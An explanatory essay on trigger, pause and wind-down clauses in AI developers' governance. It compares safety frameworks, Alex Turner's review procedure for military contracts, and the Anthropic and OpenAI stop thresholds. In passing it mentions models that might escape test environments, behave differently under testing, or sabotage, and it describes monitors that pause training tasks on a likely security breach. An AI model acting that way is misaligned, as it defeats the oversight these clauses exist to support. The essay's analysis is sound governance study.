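# Governance triggers, wind-down clauses and technology hand-off clauses in mission-driven organisations

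## What a trigger clause has to specify

A trigger clause commits an organisation in advance to a course of action if a stated condition, the *trigger*, arises. The clause may require the organisation to stop work, submit to someone else's veto, transfer technology or control, or close. Such clauses matter most in organisations founded for a public purpose, including several developers of artificial intelligence (AI), because carrying on as usual could at some point defeat that purpose.

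The main reason to decide early is that decision-makers may not be able to trust their own judgement later. Whoever runs the organisation in a crisis will have investors to satisfy, perhaps a rival a few weeks behind, and colleagues whose work a halt would waste. Even honest people under that pressure tend to read an ambiguous warning as harmless. A written promise does not remove this pressure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises work by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett, who noted that the high cost of pausing development gives AI companies a strong incentive to comply with their own commitments only superficially.

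Deciding early also makes agreement easier. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky formalised the idea for AI as "if-then commitments" and argued that they let people prepare for a catastrophe without first agreeing on whether it is imminent. His worked example starts from a "tripwire capability", an ability that would make extra safeguards necessary if a model had it. Developers would not have to pay for those safeguards on models without the ability.

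The word "trigger" has an older use in public land management, where agencies monitor a plan's effects and adjust the plan as they learn. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, define a trigger as a pre-negotiated commitment to take particular actions "if monitoring information shows x or y". Here, "crisis charter" means any standing document in which an organisation makes such a commitment, whether a founding charter, a contract or a policy on a website. "Crisis charter" is not an established legal term.

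### The documents that hold such clauses

Most AI developers put their triggers in a *safety framework*, a published policy that links dangerous AI capabilities to required safeguards. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. A framework is usually only company policy, so the company can rewrite it.

Other clauses depend on how the company itself is structured. A *public benefit corporation* (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. They may not ignore the purpose, but they need not always put it first, and shareholders normally still elect them. Nonprofit control goes further, because a charity or similar body, which has no owners, can appoint and remove the company's directors. Investors can still earn a return. A nonprofit in that position is one kind of *mission guardian*, a person or body empowered to put the mission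 above investors' wishes.

How durable a clause is depends largely on which document contains it. Executives can often change a policy alone or with the board's approval. Changing a company's founding documents normally takes a shareholder vote as well, and changing a contract takes the other party's consent.

### The nine parts

A complete clause starts with a *condition*, which should be clear enough that two people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it holds. AI developers rarely write conditions this clear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, since frameworks usually use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without stating how much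 help is meaningful. Some conditions can also stop applying even if their text stays the same. Meta's covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so it could stop covering Meta's own model if a rival released an equally dangerous one.

People often confuse the condition with a *red line*, which is a state of affairs or a use that an organisation says it will not accept. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that are operational and robustly enforced. In asking for this, the campaign recognises that a red line alone supplies only the first part of a clause.

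A trigger clause also has to specify the *evidence* that proves the condition, including which test is used, who runs it, on which version of the system, and how much doubt is tolerable. Who carries the burden of proof also matters. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records a closed-door session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, at which several participants argued that waiting for "quantifiable evidence" of psychological manipulation could mean never acting on it. Participants also pointed out that a model can behave differently under test and afterwards. A clean test result lets work continue if the clause requires proof of danger, but may not be enough if it requires proof of safety.

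Developers specify *who decides* better than they specify the other parts of a trigger clause. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for their protocols on whether to develop or deploy a model. But executives, who are also responsible for revenue, usually have final authority, and Stelling and colleagues found little challenge from boards. Where several levels of authority are involved in the decision, the clause also needs a procedure for *escalation*, or passing a finding from one level to the next.

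A *deadline* limits how long the decider may take. It is of little use without a schedule for testing, because the decider can't act in time if nobody has checked whether the trigger has been met. Naver, a South Korean internet company, commits to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold, but seven of the twelve frameworks scored 10% or less on this point. The land-management literature includes timing in the definition of a trigger. In a journal article also called *Decision-Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, triggers specify which actions an agency will take "and when".

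The *default* is what happens if the deadline passes and nobody acts. It is easy to leave out, but it matters a great deal. If work continues by default, anyone who wants to continue need only ask for one more study, whereas they would have to make a case for going on if the default were to stop.

The *consequence* is the action the clause requires. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer whose model could meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would strengthen security, restrict deployment and monitor use in real time. Many actual promises are vaguer. Developers often promise to "develop" a safeguard once the trigger is met, and outsiders can hardly judge whether a safeguard that does not exist yet would be enough.

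An *override* is a decision by a higher authority to proceed despite an adverse finding. A clause can forbid overrides, or it can allow them and specify who may order one, what written reasons they must give and whom they must tell first. Not addressing overrides is the worst choice, because the most senior person involved will then assume the power to order them. OpenAI's framework is at least explicit on this point, and gives the company's leadership "all final decisions, including accepting residual risks".

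Someone must also be able to *enforce* the clause against the people it binds. That may be a court, a regulator, a contractual partner or a mission guardian with power to remove directors. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a large developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A delayed release could also cost such a company much more than the fine. Enforcers also need information, and seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

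Finally, a trigger clause needs an *amendment rule*, which sets who can change or delete the clause, and by what vote. Without a strict rule, an organisation can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. Anthropic, by contrast, published a long explanation when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The explanation makes the change easier to judge, but all three organisations could withdraw their own promises.

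Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic down to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. They measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not how good it is, and another team might have marked some frameworks differently. The widest gap between the median company and the best available practice was in governance (20% against 75%), which includes decision rights, audit and board oversight. Banks and nuclear operators have long written such provisions. A good part of what is missing from AI clauses was therefore probably left out by choice, whereas nobody yet has a reliable way to measure some of the dangers.

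### Four consequences, from reversible to permanent

A *pause* is a reversible halt to training, testing, deployment or release. The organisation keeps its staff, equipment and models, and can resume when the reason for stopping has gone. A pause becomes harder to reverse the longer it lasts, because engineers take other jobs and money runs out. A two-year pause might put a small company out of business even if everyone intended to restart.

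A *veto* blocks one decision, such as the release of a model, without stopping the organisation's other work. Whoever holds the veto can lift it, and the proposers can submit a safer version. They cannot recover the lost time, so a veto on a product with a short commercial life may amount to cancelling it.

A *hand-off* transfers technology, rights to it, or control of the organisation to another party. OpenAI's 2018 promise to assist a rival in certain circumstances is similar. A contract can include a right to take back shares or a licence, but a hand-off of technical knowledge is close to irreversible whatever the terms, because the recipient's engineers will remember what they have learned and the recipient can copy the files.

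A *wind-down* is the orderly and permanent closure of a programme or organisation. For the closure to be orderly, someone must pay creditors, transfer or destroy dangerous materials, and decide who receives what is left. A successor can hire the same people afterwards, but it is a new organisation.

A false alarm does more harm when its consequence is harder to reverse, so it makes sense to let fairly weak evidence start a pause but to require much stronger evidence, and a decision by a more senior body, for a hand-off or closure. Theorists have worked on how to calculate how much stronger that evidence should be. A clause can also apply the consequences in stages, starting with a short pause while somebody finds out whether anything more drastic is necessary.

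### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An *automatic trigger* takes effect without any further decision. A *discretionary trigger* requires a named person or body to make a decision, but does not fix what they decide. Contingent convertible bonds, which absorb a bank's losses by turning into shares or losing their value, can have either kind. In some of these bonds, this happens when the bank's capital falls below a set ratio; in others, it happens when a supervisor judges that it should.

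An automatic trigger leaves less room for the pressures that made the organisation distrust itself, but somebody has to choose the threshold years ahead. Participants at the London session observed that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, and that this happens by degrees, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary and provoke a fight over where it lies. An automatic trigger also still requires judgement, because people choose the test and interpret the result, and someone who wants to avoid the consequence will focus on those two steps.

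A discretionary trigger works better when something unexpected happens, provided that it includes a real duty to decide. Many safety frameworks impose no such duty. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances. This wording falls short even of a discretionary trigger, because a company could comply without deciding anything. No company scored above 50% on the criterion of having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short.

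### A short clause put to the test

Suppose that an invented laboratory of forty people adopts this clause:

> If testing shows that one of our models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon, we will pause its release until adequate safeguards are in place. The chief executive will judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

It reads well, and it is no vaguer than much of what large companies publish. Most of the parts are nevertheless absent or incomplete.

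| Part | In the laboratory's clause | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Meaningful help" with a biological weapon | Any measure of "meaningful" |
| Evidence | "Testing" | Which test, who runs it, how often |
| Who decides | The chief executive, on safeguards only | Anyone to rule that the condition holds |
| Deadline | None | A time limit for the ruling |
| Default | None | What happens to the release in the meantime |
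| Consequence | A pause in release | Whether training and internal use go on |
| Override | None | Whether anyone may release the model regardless |
| Enforcement | None | Anyone who can compel the pause |
| Amendment rule | None | Who can delete the clause, and by what vote |

Suppose the laboratory's biologist runs a trial on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous work. Novices with the model complete seven steps out of ten, and novices without it complete five. She reports this to the chief executive, who has a launch in nine days and a competitor with a similar product. He reasonably thinks the two-step difference may be noise, so he orders a larger trial that will take two months and goes ahead with the launch.

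Nobody has broken the clause. "We will pause" is worded as an automatic trigger, but because "meaningful" is undefined, someone still has to judge whether the evidence meets that standard, and nobody has to do so by a set date. A stop by default would have changed the outcome, even without better science. The chief executive could still have ordered his larger trial, but the model would have been on hold until the result came in.

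### Kinds of evidence

The texts of charters, contracts and frameworks show exactly what an organisation has promised and omitted, though a company may do more or less in practice than they require. Theory and laboratory experiments can isolate a single feature, such as an automatic consequence, and show how it changes people's behaviour, but experimental subjects do not risk losing a company. Histories of clauses that were triggered show what boards and executives did when the stakes were real, but the cases are few and the participants dispute the facts. Medical funders and charities have planned and carried out hand-overs and closures, but mostly over longer periods than an AI developer could count on having.

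## An escalation procedure written out in full

The forty-person laboratory could launch its model because its clause set no deadline for a decision. In *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts* (2026), Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, sets a deadline for almost every decision. He also specifies who reviews a contract, who may overrule the reviewers, and whom the company must tell afterwards.

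Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that he drafted the 25-page proposal in March 2026, partly on vacation days, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, on 1 April. He wrote it because he expected Google to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. News of Google's contract broke on 27 April, and Turner resigned in June, according to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*. By 15 July, Turner's website carried both the essay and a generic version of the Framework for any company that provides cloud computing and AI. The Framework is an example of how to write such a procedure, but no company appears to have adopted it, so it can't show how well one works.

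### The two red lines

The use-of-force line, which Turner calls Standard 1, bars a company's AI from any system that selects and engages targets, unless a human exercises appropriate control over each engagement. An identifiable person has to form an independent judgement, so a system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to assess fails the standard, even if somebody nominally approves each one. Automated defences against incoming weapons are exempt, as are logistics and research that involves no live targets.

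Standard 2, the profiling line, bars the use of AI to turn bulk data into profiles, threat assessments or risk scores of people whom investigators have not already identified on the basis of specific facts. It covers data an agency buys as well as data it collects. Analysing an individual also requires a judge's approval if that person is in the United States, or is a US citizen or permanent resident elsewhere.

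Neither line contains a number. The reviewers keep a list of factors, such as how many recommendations each human checks and how long each decision takes, but they weigh these case by case. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about the same contract, so the procedure depends heavily on who the reviewers are and what happens to their finding.

Google also says it has red lines against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Its Pentagon contract includes a sentence to the effect that the AI "should not be used" for either without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful uses. Turner, who considers the sentence non-binding, tried to add the escalation procedure.

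### Who sits on the Review Body

The seven-member Defense AI Review Body judges whether a contract crosses either line. At least four members come from AI research or development, and two come from teams that work on defence or other public-sector contracts. The remaining seat goes to someone from outside AI research, such as a specialist in the law of armed conflict, if the company's Chief Scientist thinks their expertise would help. Two or three members hold top-secret clearance and write unclassified summaries of secret contracts for the rest.

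The two public-sector members must recuse themselves from any contract that their own team or reporting chain originated, negotiated or mainly manages. They may still vote on other defence contracts. The Body needs four members for a quorum. At least four full-time staff support it, and none of these staff may work in defence sales. Members spend at least a fifth of their working time on reviews, and managers may not hold that work against them when deciding pay or promotion.

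Only the Chief Scientist can remove a member mid-term, and he or she must explain the removal in writing to the whole Body. The Chief Scientist also appoints the members, chooses the Chair and is the first to rule on the Body's findings. Turner describes the Chief Scientist as the "single root of trust" in his design. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner suggested over lunch in March that Dean should head the Body, but Dean did not take up the idea.

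Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported in August that Dean was leaving to found a startup. If Google had adopted the Framework that spring, it would have lost its root of trust within months. Turner provided for this by having the Chair take over the power to appoint members and rule on findings when a Chief Scientist leaves or the company abolishes the post. The text leaves open whether a new Chief Scientist would get those powers back.

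The Body classifies each contract as compliant, requiring modification or non-compliant. Unlike some bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, it cannot block anything. Turner makes one exception, which is that a company must get the Body's approval before it removes, changes or bypasses the monitoring, usage records, classifiers and suspension controls it needs to notice a breach. Google's actual contract, by contrast, obliges Google to help adjust safety settings and filters at the government's request.

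### One contract, with dates

Suppose a border agency wants a model to score travellers for risk, using location data bought from brokers. One of the Body's AI researchers judges that this plausibly crosses the profiling line, so the company cannot sign the contract until the Body has reviewed it. If the agency had wanted only translation, the company could have signed at once, and the Body would have checked the contract within 15 business days.

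On Monday 1 March 2027 the Body confirms that it has all the documents. It then has ten business days to rule on the contract, and can extend this by up to ten more by issuing a written hold. It uses all twenty days and finds the contract non-compliant on 29 March. The table shows how the finding is then escalated, assuming each person takes the full time allowed.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date | If nobody acts |
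|---|---|---|---|
| The Body reviews the contract | 10 business days, plus 10 | 29 March | The company may sign |
| The Body reports its finding to the Chief Scientist | 2 business days | 31 March | The contract stays on hold |
| The Chief Scientist elects to proceed or escalates to the CEO | 2 business days | 2 April | The contract stays on hold |
| The CEO elects to proceed or orders changes | No limit | 2 April (assumed) | The contract stays on hold |
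| The CEO explains a decision to proceed, in writing | 30 days | 2 May | The contract stays on hold |
| The Body votes on whether to maintain its finding | No limit | 3 May (assumed) | The finding goes no further |
| The Body sends the papers to a board committee | 10 business days | 17 May | The committee has nothing to consider |

The escalation takes eleven weeks and could take longer. The table assumes that the CEO decides on the day the finding arrives and that the Body votes on the first working day after it receives the explanation, but neither has a deadline. The opening ten days also start only when the Body confirms that the documents are complete, and the Body defines completeness. Turner describes delays as capped at ten days in his introduction, but his clauses do not provide for that.

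The company may not sign a contract until the CEO has written the explanation, but the CEO can make the wait much shorter by writing it the same afternoon. The company could then sign, putting the contract in force before the Body replies or the board becomes involved. The 30-day limit matters more for contracts already running, because the company can continue them while the explanation is outstanding.

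A finding under the use-of-force line needs the votes of five of the seven members to reach the board, and one under the profiling line needs six. Only five members have no career stake in defence revenue, so a profiling finding needs the vote of at least one of the two public-sector members. If both have recused themselves, five votes remain, and the Framework has no rule for lowering the threshold. On a literal reading, the finding about the border agency could then never reach the board, even if all five remaining members supported it.

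The committee may ask for a briefing but need not do anything. Turner included the route to the board partly as a bargaining chip that Google's negotiators could strike out without damaging the rest. A company that adopted the Framework after hard bargaining might well have an escalation procedure that stops at the CEO.

### Silence, delay and empty seats

If the Body issues neither a hold nor a finding in time during the initial review, the company may sign the contract. This limits delays to sales, but a contract can go through because the Body's seven members, who have other jobs, were too busy that fortnight. The company must provide extra members or resources if the Body cannot keep up, but someone would first have to acknowledge that it was falling behind.

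After an adverse finding, a new contract stays on hold until the Chief Scientist or CEO either starts corrective action or explains the decision to proceed, so the CEO's lack of a deadline does little harm. An existing contract continues by default. The 30-day period for explaining a decision to proceed begins only when someone makes that decision, so a CEO who never formally decides never has to explain. The annual report would then list the finding as pending or unresolved, not as an override.

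Turner sets targets for repairing contracts that predate the Framework. The company would have 30 days to fix a targeting system that crossed the use-of-force line, 90 days to stop untargeted profiling of people in the United States, and a year for other programmes. Leadership can override these findings too.

If the Body falls below four members, every new contract that needs prior review goes on hold until the Body has a quorum again. The Chief Scientist has 30 days to fill the seats. Without the hold, executives could leave seats empty and wait for the review period to expire.

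A stricter design would put contracts on hold whenever the Body was silent. Sales staff would blame the Body for every late deal, and Turner was trying to limit their opposition. Setting a deadline for the CEO on existing contracts would have much smaller drawbacks, as would counting votes as a share of non-recused members.

### Cutting off a customer

Once a contract is running, the company must be able to suspend the service within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It doesn't have to suspend the service if the model runs on its own cloud, or on a customer's machines with a live connection to the company. A footnote leaves that decision to the Chief Scientist and CEO, who may choose a partial restriction if a sudden cut-off would endanger personnel. For agencies that buy access through the ordinary commercial cloud, the company must suspend the service within the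 72 hours.

If a customer blocks the company's monitoring, staff access or audits, the company must suspend the service within 15 days unless it regains sufficient access. This is the nearest thing to an automatic trigger in the procedure. No one has to prove misuse first, which is sensible because blocking the monitoring also hides the evidence. The company could not monitor or suspend anything on machines with no outside connection, so the Framework allows such installations only for work like translation or maintenance, and only with models from which researchers have removed general targeting and profiling abilities.

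A government might reject these powers or contest their use. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often require companies to retain no data, which would rule out much of the monitoring. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* quotes Jessica Tillipman, an expert on US procurement law, as saying that a contractor usually cannot terminate a contract just because the government has broken it. Many recent AI deals may be "Other Transaction" agreements, which fall outside the standard federal contracting rules. Lawfare explains that the safeguards in these agreements are whatever the parties have negotiated. A right to suspend would therefore have to be in the contract, because an internal policy does not bind the customer.

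### Making abolition visible

Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but the company removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Turner wanted his Body to be harder to dismantle. Under its amendment rule, leadership can change, suspend or dissolve the Body only after giving every employee who works on the AI concerned 30 days' written notice, with reasons. The Body keeps all its powers during the notice period. If leadership proposes to dissolve it, employees also receive the current year's report and a list of unresolved findings of non-compliance.

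Google announced its 2025 change in a public blog post. Turner's rule would also have required a month's warning and a list of the findings that the abolition would bury.

The rule also requires notice of indirect changes: a budget cut, a reorganisation that moves AI work out of the Body's reach, a seat left vacant for more than 30 days or a restriction on access. The Body can also act on its own if a majority concludes that somebody has seriously impaired its work. The Chief Scientist then has 15 days to fix the problem. If the Body decides by another majority vote that the problem has not been fixed, it must tell the employees within 24 hours. A member who resigns over the handling of a finding also tells the employees so, in general terms, without needing anyone's permission.

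All of this disclosure is internal, so no regulator, court or member of the public receives the report. An executive who skipped the notice period would be breaking company policy but not the law.

### Disclosure instead of a veto

Turner expected Google's cloud division to push deals through any loophole and its lawyers to do little to tighten his wording. So he made concessions by giving the cloud division two of the seven seats, limiting recusals to members' own deals, and keeping reviews short. Legal privilege would prevent plaintiffs from demanding to see the Body's deliberations. He also gave the company a selfish reason to agree. A US appeals court had just upheld a $42 million verdict against CACI, a defence contractor, over torture at Abu Ghraib prison. Turner argued that records of careful review would help an AI company defend itself against a similar claim, though they would help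 less if they showed the CEO overriding the reviewers.

The absence of a veto is the largest concession, but Turner also argues for disclosure on its own merits. Executives who override a finding must respond to it in writing. All AI staff then learn from the annual report how many times this happened and whether the Chief Scientist or the CEO was responsible, but not what the finding was. An employee assigned to a project can ask for its status and must get an answer within ten business days. If the answer is that leadership has overridden a finding, the company may not force that employee to keep working on the project. A project could therefore lose some of its engineers long before the annual report came out.

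Hassabis had argued against this kind of structure before Turner proposed it. In an interview for the book *The Infinity Machine*, he looked back on his failed attempt to win DeepMind more independence from Google. He concluded that a governance board would probably fail when it was needed most, and that anyone who drew bright lines years ahead would probably draw them in the wrong places. He preferred to earn trust and influence decisions from the inside. Turner replies that an insider faces the same pressure, with no transparency and with shares and friendships at stake. He cites the April contract as a sign of how little this approach achieves.

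That reply is a sound objection to relying on Hassabis alone, but it does not show that disclosure would work better. Leadership could override every finding and still comply with the Framework. The only penalty would be employees' reaction, and Turner had judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because he thought only a few stars had leverage. Events in 2026 largely support his view. More than 600 employees signed a letter against classified work, and Google signed the contract anyway. Several employees have since said publicly that they resigned over it. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reported another such resignation in October. By then, six months of open dissent had not ended the company's military work.

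Employees and reviewers have still had some influence. Google gave up a military contract in 2018 after staff protests. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg reporting that Turner cites. Its official reason was a lack of resources. The April letter-writers also had less information than the Framework would have given them. Google never announced the contract internally, and Turner heard about it through a group chat. A formal finding by senior colleagues would have been harder to dismiss than a newspaper report.

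Disclosure would probably have mattered most for contracts like the drone contest, where the money was modest and executives were open to persuasion. It would probably not have stopped the April deal. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Executives would have had little reason to risk the same treatment over a line in an internal report. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away. He adds that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have built a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. A veto would have made refusal more likely, but it would also have given executives a stronger motive to pack the Body with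 allies or abolish it.

### Replies to the proposal

Few people have responded publicly to the clauses. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Turner says that Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the Framework, but that they never gave him an assessment. By his account, some of their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. He also reports that an unnamed expert on military law called the draft "actually pretty good".

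Commentators have mostly discussed the resignation. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* treats it as a cautionary tale about the conditions on which DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google. One commenter on Turner's essay suggested that technology companies might do better to agree to the government's demands and then quietly stall. Turner answered that Google's contract left no room for that, and that he could not see who in Google's leadership would try.

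Other writers, discussing military AI in general, doubt that a company should set these limits at all. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* argues that in a democracy the people and their elected representatives should set them. Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* calls on legislators to create independent review bodies with security clearance and the authority to check that safeguards work in classified systems. It also wants AI developers to report publicly which safeguards their government contracts include and which they have waived. Turner's Body is not independent in this way and does not report to the public.

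He does not claim that it should be permanent. The company may retire a red line once Congress passes corresponding binding rules with independent enforcement, but only if the Chief Scientist and five of the seven members agree that the law is at least as strict.

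## Thresholds at which AI developers say they will stop

Turner's red lines deal with what a customer does with a finished model. Safety frameworks have to start earlier, because a model can be dangerous during training, when someone might steal it or it might escape its test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each name abilities at which they would delay or stop development as well as release. OpenAI would halt only until it has written a suitable safety standard. Anthropic commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors or if they are also being careful.

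### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more than a year older. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. It was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the highest threshold for cybersecurity.

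| Part | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for stopping | A "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI automation that doubles the pace of AI progress | A "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement |
| Test | No fixed test; staff write a risk analysis | Automated tests with preset scores, further research if needed, then an overall judgement |
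| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, or the board and Anthropic's Trust if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | The CEO or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board may reverse the decision |
| Deadline | None for deciding to delay; a public risk report every three to six months | None |
| Consequence | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
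| Exceptions | No duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival | Required safeguards may be weaker if a rival goes ahead without comparable ones |
| Amendment rule | The CEO and the Officer propose, and the board approves after consulting the Trust | The Advisory Group recommends, and the CEO or a delegate decides |
| Left unsaid | How large a "significant lead" is, and how near "soon" is | What a Critical standard contains, and whether the halt covers other models |

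OpenAI calls an ability Critical if it opens up a new route to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In cybersecurity, a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. At the lower "High" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release, but it does not have to stop development.

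OpenAI may resume development halted at the Critical level once it has specified what a Critical standard requires, provided that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The executives who approve the standard also judge whether the safeguards meet it. OpenAI did not define the standard in April 2025 because it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might already have reached that level, and on 18 August it was still working on the update.

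OpenAI and Anthropic both have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's is met by either a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or a jump between model generations that takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited for the second sign, it would recognise the speed-up late, because three months at that pace would bring as much progress as fifteen months in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace, so it should be reached earlier if both companies could measure progress accurately.

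One of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It measures progress by "effective scaleup", which multiplies growth in computing power by gains in efficiency. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace brings two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the annual gain to threefold, but AI systems doing research kept it at ninefold. They would have doubled the pace that humans could manage alone, since 3 × 3 = 9, but under the July wording Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. It reasons that a steady trend will probably stay steady. But the pace could double as soon as the shortage ended, so a lot depends on whether Anthropic anticipates this.

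Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's broader promise that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. The promise sets a limit but doesn't define what would trigger a stop. OpenAI adds that the choice must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", but nobody is responsible for deciding whether either condition is met.

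Anthropic's delay commitment is narrow and does not cover models that cross either of its two biological weapons thresholds. One threshold is for models that help people with basic training make known weapons, and the other is for models that could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists able to develop new ones. For both, Anthropic promises to keep up protections at least as strong as its existing set, which it calls ASL-3. For the second, more dangerous threshold, it says the industry should probably have security at about level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research institute, but it does not promise to reach that level itself before going ahead.

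### Proving that a model has crossed the line

Certain scores on OpenAI's automated tests suggest that a model has reached a threshold, but they aren't conclusive. The Safety Advisory Group also weighs how reliable the tests were, and it can ask for "deep dive" research, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. OpenAI treats any one round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. This caution is sensible, but the framework sets no time limit for the extra research.

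Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It stopped on the grounds that they might miss new dangers or set off false alarms. Its staff now have to argue that a model is safe enough, which has become harder as models improve. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

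Anthropic requires external review of only some risk reports. It must obtain at least one review if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the company may decide before they reply. Anthropic hopes reviews will be finished before the board considers a report, but does not yet require this.

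OpenAI's stopping rules are clearest for day-to-day monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that monitors models as they use tools during training and testing. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule specifies a condition, who decides, a deadline and a default, which is far more than the framework provides for a Critical model. However, it stops only a single task, which disrupts the company much less than halting a whole model.

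OpenAI has also begun to make stopping the default at some larger steps, so that people who want to proceed must first show that it is safe. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring written safety evidence before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, could continue. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would turn this proposal into a rule.

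Google DeepMind and Meta take a similar approach. In 2025, Google DeepMind's framework set "critical capability levels". Once a model reached one, the company could release it only after an "appropriate governance function" had approved a case for the model's safety. Under Meta's blunter framework of February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk. However, the duty to stop depended on the "uniquely enable" condition, and a rival's release could mean that a model no longer met it.

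### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The October 2024 version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated those words in May 2025. The promise as worded did not depend on what competitors did.

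Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, a model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. From October 2024, the trigger was discretionary, and the same finding led only to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer thought these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, justified the stricter safeguards.

Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the first policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and one set had not been designed to show the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much riskier. It dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. That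 may well be right, but a company has little reason to worry about missing a deadline if it can respond by extending it.

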